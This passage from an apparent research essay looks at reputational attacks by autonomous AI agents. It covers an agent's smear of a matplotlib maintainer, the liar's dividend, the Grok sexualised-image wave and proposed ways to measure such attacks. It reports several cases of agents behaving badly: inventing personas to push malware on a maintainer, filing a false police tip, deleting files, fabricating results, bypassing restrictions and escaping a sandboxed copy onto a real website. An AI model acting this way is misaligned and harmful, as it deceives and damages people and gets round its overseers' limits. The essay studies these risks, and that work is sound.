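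In some later models, imperfect information does less harm to cooperation. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that cooperation can be stable if people grade each other on a scale instead of as either good or bad. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, missing information mainly affected how quickly a population reached a stable state.

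Discussion also helps only if most participants are honest, and a swarm of agents with invented personas could join in. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other people's. When outside information became unreliable, the players tended to ignore it, which is a sensible response to lies but also means ignoring true information.

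### When false accusations outnumber true ones

People who ignore accusations lose information about who is likely to be guilty, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are guilty of some misconduct. If half of them are accused, along with 0.5 per cent of the 9,900 innocent people, there are 50 true accusations and about 50 false ones. An accused person is then guilty about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for someone picked at random from the population.

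Now suppose that agents raise the rate of false accusations to 5 per cent. There would be 495 false accusations and still 50 true ones, so the chance that an accused person is guilty would fall to about 9 per cent.

Readers who adjust to this change will stop acting on accusations. That protects the 495 innocent people, but it also protects the 50 guilty ones, whose victims may stop coming forward because nobody listens. This harm can occur even if the agents never fool anyone. Readers who don't adjust will shun 495 innocent people, up from about 50.

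Readers could lose less by considering who is making an accusation. Suppose that half of the original accusations, true and false alike, came from people who gave their names, and all the extra false ones are anonymous. A named accusation is still true about half the time, but an anonymous one is now true only about 5 per cent of the time. Employers could keep listening to named accusers, but they would be less likely to believe people who can't safely give their names, such as an employee who wants to report her manager.

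*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion about recordings. Once most genuine recordings carry a cryptographic signature, people can trust the signed ones but have more reason to doubt the rest, which puts "a price on not signing".

A rate of 5 per cent is far higher than agents have reached so far. In a country of 100 million adults, it would take almost five million false accusations, whereas the attack on Shambaugh is the only well-documented attack that an agent probably made unprompted. But the rate could be much higher in a small group that often deals with agents. If 2,000 people maintained the most widely used free software, about 100 false accusations would bring the rate among them to 5 per cent. Accusations could therefore become useless in one exposed profession long before they became useless in society as a whole.

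Because of belief echoes, real readers may do worse than either kind of reader in the example. They could become too suspicious to believe a true accusation and still think less of an innocent person because of a false one. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments in which a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing influenced people even when they were warned that it was fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a similar finding about politicians.

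### The liar's dividend

When fakes are so common that readers become suspicious of everything, guilty people can dismiss true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. After the attack on Shambaugh, a maintainer who really had bullied newcomers could plausibly claim that an agent had invented the complaints because he rejected its code.

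*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while another blamed political opponents.

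When participants had read about the scandal in text, the two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The false claims also won some support from people in the other party, so the dividend doesn't seem to depend on party loyalty. That makes it more likely that a private person could benefit too.

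False claims were much less effective against video. They produced no significant gain in support in three of the four tests, and a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in the fourth, just after the 2022 elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people find video harder to dismiss, but they note that the wording may also have mattered. Politicians denied the text stories but had to claim that someone had faked the videos, which may be harder to believe.

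The experiments give less support to the idea that AI has made lying more useful to politicians. Calling a story misinformation did not work significantly better than denying it, which politicians could always do. The false claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing, which is some evidence against a general collapse of trust. But participants saw only one or two such claims, and years of them might have a different effect.

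A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

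This result is weaker than it looks, because an apology admits the fault. The politician might have done just as well by saying nothing, which the experiment didn't test. The researchers estimate that only about 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people's doubts about the video, so most of the gap may reflect the damage done by apologizing.

Text matters most for private accusations, since much of the evidence of bullying or harassment at work consists of emails and messages. People could already deny that their messages were real, because anyone can type a fake one without AI. If AI agents carried out reputational attacks, the accused could also blame an agent for the messages, and the victim's real evidence could look like part of a campaign.

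*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a false claim of fakery can help a defendant in court even if the judges reject it. For example, a military commander facing a genuine video of an unlawful order could gain a procedural advantage by saying that someone had cloned his voice. This is a legal argument about what could happen in international criminal cases, and the paper doesn't measure how often defendants try this or what they gain.

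People can also reject the truth without a liar encouraging them. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, describes people dismissing accurate but unwelcome information as a deepfake. Schroeder and colleagues expect accusers to face something similar, because people will inevitably mistake some genuine users for bots, and others will deliberately call them bots to discredit them. A victim who posted her story from a new account might have to prove she was a real person before anyone considered it.

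### The images made with Grok

The closest thing to a real test of mass personal attacks came from people using an AI tool. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Users could type a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including images of men and children. According to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the group found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies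 more than 23,000 overall.

Both estimates relied on AI models to sort the images, though the newspaper's reporters checked a selection by hand. Neither estimate gives the number of victims, because a user could make many pictures of the same woman. Most of the people shown were probably not famous. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports a separate analysis by the research group AI Forensics, in which an AI model recognised public figures in only 6 per cent of the generated images, though it may have missed some.

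These images could do harm without deceiving anyone. A woman whose colleagues know that a picture of her is fake may still feel humiliated that they have seen it, and proving it fake can't undo that. The target of a false article can say more in reply, as Shambaugh's case showed.

X and the authorities reacted within days. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Several countries banned Grok, an AFP report on SpaceDaily says. The governments of Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating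 sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok until the end of 2026.

Although this was fast for governments, it was slow for the victims. The newspaper's estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, and 11 days passed before X's first restriction. Legal consequences took much longer. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. In September, it had warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

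The case is fairly good evidence that institutions can withstand a wave of personal attacks. Millions of abusive images appeared in less than two weeks, and there is no sign that courts, employers or newspapers stopped working as a result. The case is much less encouraging for victims, because the main protections arrived after most of the harm.

The Grok case is also a poor guide to how quickly anyone could stop smears by independent agents. One company ran Grok and could restrict it for everyone, but nobody can restrict all OpenClaw agents. Grok's images were also easy to find and often obviously abusive. A regulator can recognise a sexualised picture of a child at a glance, but might need weeks to find out whether someone really bullied a colleague. Thousands of false accusations scattered across small blogs might never be recognised as a single event.

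### Private harm, withdrawal and institutional failure

The harm could reach three levels. At the first, many people suffer private harm, such as humiliation or a lost job. At the second, people leave public roles, or never take them up, because they fear attacks. At the third, institutions fail at their work. For example, courts can't establish what happened, or nobody maintains important software.

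The Grok case shows that people can use AI tools to harm individuals. There is no comparable evidence about misaligned agents.

Some evidence supports the second level, but it comes mainly from abuse by people. For example, some of the surveyed women in journalism said they censored themselves to avoid abuse. Matplotlib's developers kept working after the attack on Shambaugh. Schroeder and colleagues expect mass harassment by swarms to make people withdraw, but this is still a forecast.

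Withdrawal could become serious even if few people quit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of projects has 1,000 volunteers, and that each year 10 per cent of them leave and 100 new ones join, so the total stays the same. If fear of attacks raised the share leaving to 12 per cent and put off 20 of the 100 newcomers each year, the total would gradually fall by a third, to about 667. Many of the missing people would never have joined or been attacked.

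No evidence yet shows harm at the third level, institutional failure. The elections of 2024 and 2026 went ahead without the damage many people had predicted. Experiments on the liar's dividend found modest changes in opinion, but did not find that institutions could no longer establish the truth. The case for institutional failure rests on forecasts and on models that leave out most of what institutions do to protect themselves. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that failure is likely.

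Institutions also differ in how well they can withstand losing people. A newspaper with 200 journalists can lose several and still publish every day. If Collin had quit XZ Utils because of the abuse, the project would have had no maintainer, or perhaps only the contributor who later put a backdoor in it.

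## What evidence would tell the two futures apart

Shambaugh expected serious harm in another generation or two of AI, so he could still be right even though no institution had failed by the end of 2026. But his prediction can't be checked without a deadline, and "generation" is too vague to set one.

### When the prediction falls due

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists the main models that companies released around the time of the attack. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 in March. By October, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 were in use. The testing company Vals AI compared all six that month, according to TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*.

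Counting only whole-number releases as new generations is fairer than counting every numbered release, since companies often give small improvements a new decimal. By that count, one generation has passed since the attack, with GPT going from 5 to 6 and Claude Opus from 4 to 5. GPT-6 followed GPT-5 by a little over a year, which would put the next generation in late 2027. If every numbered release counted, OpenAI alone would have been through two generations since the attack, and the threat should already be visible.

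Operators also need time to adopt new models, and damage to a career takes time to show. The end of 2028 therefore seems a reasonable deadline, though Shambaugh never named a date. Delayed model releases could push it back. In September, for example, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

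### What happened between February and December 2026

No second attack as clear as MJ Rathbun's seems to have come to light by early December. The closest case came from a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malware. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Anthropic found the model "very difficult" to divert, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

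The XZ Utils attacker probably used the same method, and this case suggests that an agent can adopt it without a human planning it. But there is no report that the model published anything damaging about the maintainer. The test conditions were also unusual. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, which seems to describe the same test, the institute gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

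Two other cases are less like a reputational attack. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising on web forms. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* reports that the model claimed to have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam. The model accused nobody in particular and had no grievance, but the case shows that an agent can invent evidence about a crime just to complete a task.

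In the other case, Meta suspended a businessman's Facebook pages, and his agent sent more than 100 messages to politicians, regulators, journalists and others. He got the pages back after a senator's office became involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*. This was not a misaligned attack on a person, because he welcomed the campaign and its target was a large company. But it suggests that a persistent agent can help reverse a decision without smearing anyone.

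The incidents in *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, a late-November round-up by the Daily Caller News Foundation, mostly involve private information. In one, Meta's Muse read an employee's messages on the encrypted app Signal. An agent that reads private messages could find material for blackmail, but the round-up mentions no agent that blackmailed anyone.

### What the existing counts measure

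The AI Incident Database, which lists the attack on Shambaugh as Incident 1373, relies heavily on news reports. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries between May and July, but this is not the number of incidents that happened in those months, because editors add entries after the event. A rise in the total could also have nothing to do with agents, because the entries cover very different problems. Incident 1697, for example, is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*).

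The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from news articles and had about 18,700 by the end of October. Each news event counts as one entry, however many cases it involves. The monitor has one entry for a study of nearly 700 cases, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), one for more than 300 cases in July, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), and one for a story about students cheating with smart glasses. The OECD adds that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so whether they are rising or falling depends on what they are compared with.

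Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, conducted the study of nearly 700 cases. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour. They collected 3.4 million posts from X that contained images or shared chatbot conversations. One language model discarded about 95 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least 5.

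The attack on Shambaugh was the only incident to score 8, and none scored 9. It counts as related behaviour rather than covert action because the agent published its article openly. Most of the other incidents described in the study involve deleted files, invented results or bypassed restrictions. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored only 5, which can mean partial evidence or a minor act. The study is useful evidence that agents disobey people in ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether attacks on people are becoming more common.

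Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that seemed to report scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7. This suggests that more online discussion doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or changes in reporting could explain the increase. The last month began on 9 February, the day before Shambaugh closed the agent's request, so it also coincided with the excitement about OpenClaw and the news coverage of the attack.

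Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the think tank counted more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) calls July's total a record, but it may be little higher than the 319 counted in the month to 12 March. If the counting method stayed the same, the count fell between March and June, and the rise in July at least partly reversed that fall. Most of the reports came from software developers on X, so a case of an agent smearing a nurse or a teacher could easily be missing from the count.

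### Why attacks per active agent is a better measure

Publicity can make attacks seem to be rising or falling more than they are. After the first famous attack, people look for others and report cases they would once have ignored. Later, journalists may lose interest and leave most attacks unreported.

The number of active agents also affects what a rise in attacks means. Suppose, using invented figures, that known attacks rise from one to ten in a year while active agents rise from 200,000 to 10 million. Known attacks per million agents then fall from five to one. If the share of attacks that become known also rises, from one in 20 to one in four, the true totals are 20 and 40, and the true rate falls from 100 per million agents to four.

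It is also hard to tell which attacks were unprompted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that misalignment, not malicious prompting, probably explained the matplotlib case, but the operator's anonymous account is an important part of their evidence. Operators who ordered an attack have a strong reason to blame the agent. Researchers should therefore count uncertain cases separately and report a range. If two attacks were clearly unprompted, three were ordered and five were uncertain, the range would be two to seven unprompted attacks.

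Attacks per active agent is the better measure of whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because total attacks can rise simply with the number of agents. An agent could count as active if it posted or submitted something in public during the month. Attacks per refusal would be better still, since an agent whose work nobody rejects has less reason to retaliate. GitHub could estimate this for agents it can recognise, and AI companies could do so for their own models, but nobody can do it well for open-weight models on private computers.

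The total number of attacks still matters to victims, but nobody seems to be reliably tracking either the total or the rate. On 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples. Verma (2026) argues more broadly in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do.

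### Six indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels for tracking warning signs. Level 0 means no signs of trouble, Level 1 means signs only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Unprompted reputational attacks were at roughly Level 2 in December 2026. The indicators below are narrower than these levels and include effects on the target.

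| Indicator | If attacks become a serious threat | If they stay a limited nuisance | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted attacks per active agent | Stays level or rises as models improve | Could rise or fall | Not measured; one probable attack since February 2026 |
| Share of attacks with a documented loss to the target, such as a job | Rises | Stays low as readers get used to smears | Not measured; no lost job known in Shambaugh's case |
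| Decisions reversed under pressure | Become common, especially among lone volunteers | Stay rare | Not measured; matplotlib kept its rule |
| Share of chatbot answers that repeat a planted accusation | Stays high or rises | Falls as companies correct their products | Not measured for accusations; Guerra and colleagues found planted pages on harmless topics in 31 per cent of answers |
| Time until readers can see a correction | Lengthens as attacks multiply | Shortens | Not measured; about a day for Shambaugh's reply |
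| Share of operators identified by name | Stays low | Rises | Not measured; MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, Tom's did not |

Documented losses and reversed decisions would distinguish the two futures better than the attack rate, but they are also the easiest evidence to miss. The attack rate is not enough on its own, because frequent attacks may do little harm and the total number of attacks can rise while the rate falls.

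An anonymous survey could find some of the hidden cases. Each year, researchers could ask a random sample of maintainers, editors and other gatekeepers whether an agent had threatened or smeared them, and whether they had changed a decision or quit as a result. Respondents could not always tell an agent from a person, but they would know how they had responded.

### Repeating the rejection on successive models

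A laboratory test could show whether newer models are more or less likely to attack. Researchers would build a closed copy of a code-hosting site, with fictional maintainers and a blog where the agent could publish. They would give each model MJ Rathbun's personality file and a small coding task, then have a maintainer reject its code in the same words every time. The models would include open-weight ones and range from those available in February 2026 to the newest. For comparison, some agents would get OpenClaw's default file, and others would have their code accepted.

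Vals AI's comparison shows why researchers need to test each model many times. The company asked six assistants to recover a £350 train fare after the deadline had passed and to try everything possible. In the simulation, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in 12 weeks. Vals AI tested each model only once, so some of this gap may be chance. To reliably detect a rise in the attack rate from 5 to 10 per cent, researchers would need about 430 runs per model.

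Raters who did not know which model had written a post would then judge whether it named the maintainer, invented facts or motives, used personal information or made a threat. They would also score how damaging the post would seem to a reader who knew nothing about the dispute. At least two people should rate each post, because such judgements vary. When two experts scored 52 posts for Shaffer Shane and colleagues, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

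The copy would need to be disconnected from the internet. Anthropic had a research model practise on a copy of a government form, and when the copy failed to load, the model submitted the form on the real website. Researchers should also change the names and details, since newer models may have read about MJ Rathbun in training. Even then, some models may realize they are being tested, as Gemini did in Vals AI's simulation after an error in a web form.

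A steady fall in the attack rate across two generations, including among open-weight models, would count against the escalation view. If the rate held steady or rose while the raters found the posts more damaging, that would count against the hope that better judgement will solve the problem, but it would not refute the limits view, which is mainly about what happens after publication.

If a model made no attacks in 1,000 runs, its true attack rate would probably be below 0.3 per cent. But a rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce 3,000 attacks for every million refusals.

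### A hiring trial with fictional candidates

The persuasion experiments so far have mostly tested political messages, so a hiring trial would fill a larger gap. Researchers would ask recruiters to choose which of five fictional applicants to interview, using CVs and a prepared page of search results for each name. Chance would decide what the recruiter found about one of the five:

- nothing bad
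- an anonymous article accusing the applicant of bullying colleagues
- the same article and the applicant's reply
- a similar accusation supported by a court record

With about 385 recruiters in each group, or 1,540 in all, the trial could reliably detect a fall in interview offers from 50 to 40 per cent. Researchers could repeat the trial with a chatbot's summary in place of the search results, to see whether the summary makes recruiters treat the accused applicant more harshly. They could also give the same material directly to screening tools. The accusations would never appear on the public web, and researchers would tell the recruiters afterwards that the applicants were invented.

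If the anonymous article lowered the applicant's success rate by ten percentage points or more, and the reply recovered little of that, the result would be strong evidence against the claim that readers discount accusers without standing. If the article made almost no difference, the result would be evidence against the claim that such attacks work, at least in hiring. A trial of this size could not prove that the article had no effect, because a measured difference of zero would still be consistent with a true loss of about seven points. Narrowing that to two points would take about 5,000 assessments per group, which would be expensive if recruiters made them but easy if software did.

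The court record would help test the claim about social order. Recruiters should respond more strongly to a documented accusation than to an anonymous one. If researchers repeated the trial every year and the difference in response shrank, recruiters would be losing the ability to tell deserved bad reputations from manufactured ones. That would indicate institutional damage even if the average applicant lost no more interviews than before.

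### Results that would count against each view

Both sides should agree on thresholds before the results arrive, because afterwards either side could read almost any outcome as support for its view. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the survey of gatekeepers could supply the most important ones.

Shambaugh's prediction will have failed if anonymous accusations make little difference in the hiring trial and if, by the end of 2028, agents are at least ten times as common as in 2026 but fewer than one gatekeeper in 100 has changed a decision or quit because of an agent's attack. This would be true even if agents were publishing thousands of smears a year.

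The limits view would be very hard to defend if more than one gatekeeper in 20 had given in or quit, and the share was still rising after several years of publicity. Its defenders expect people and institutions to adapt after the first few shocks, so an early surge in harm followed by a fall would fit their view. If the surge came mainly from attacks that people had ordered, it would show that AI-assisted smears were a serious threat, but not that misaligned agents were the cause.
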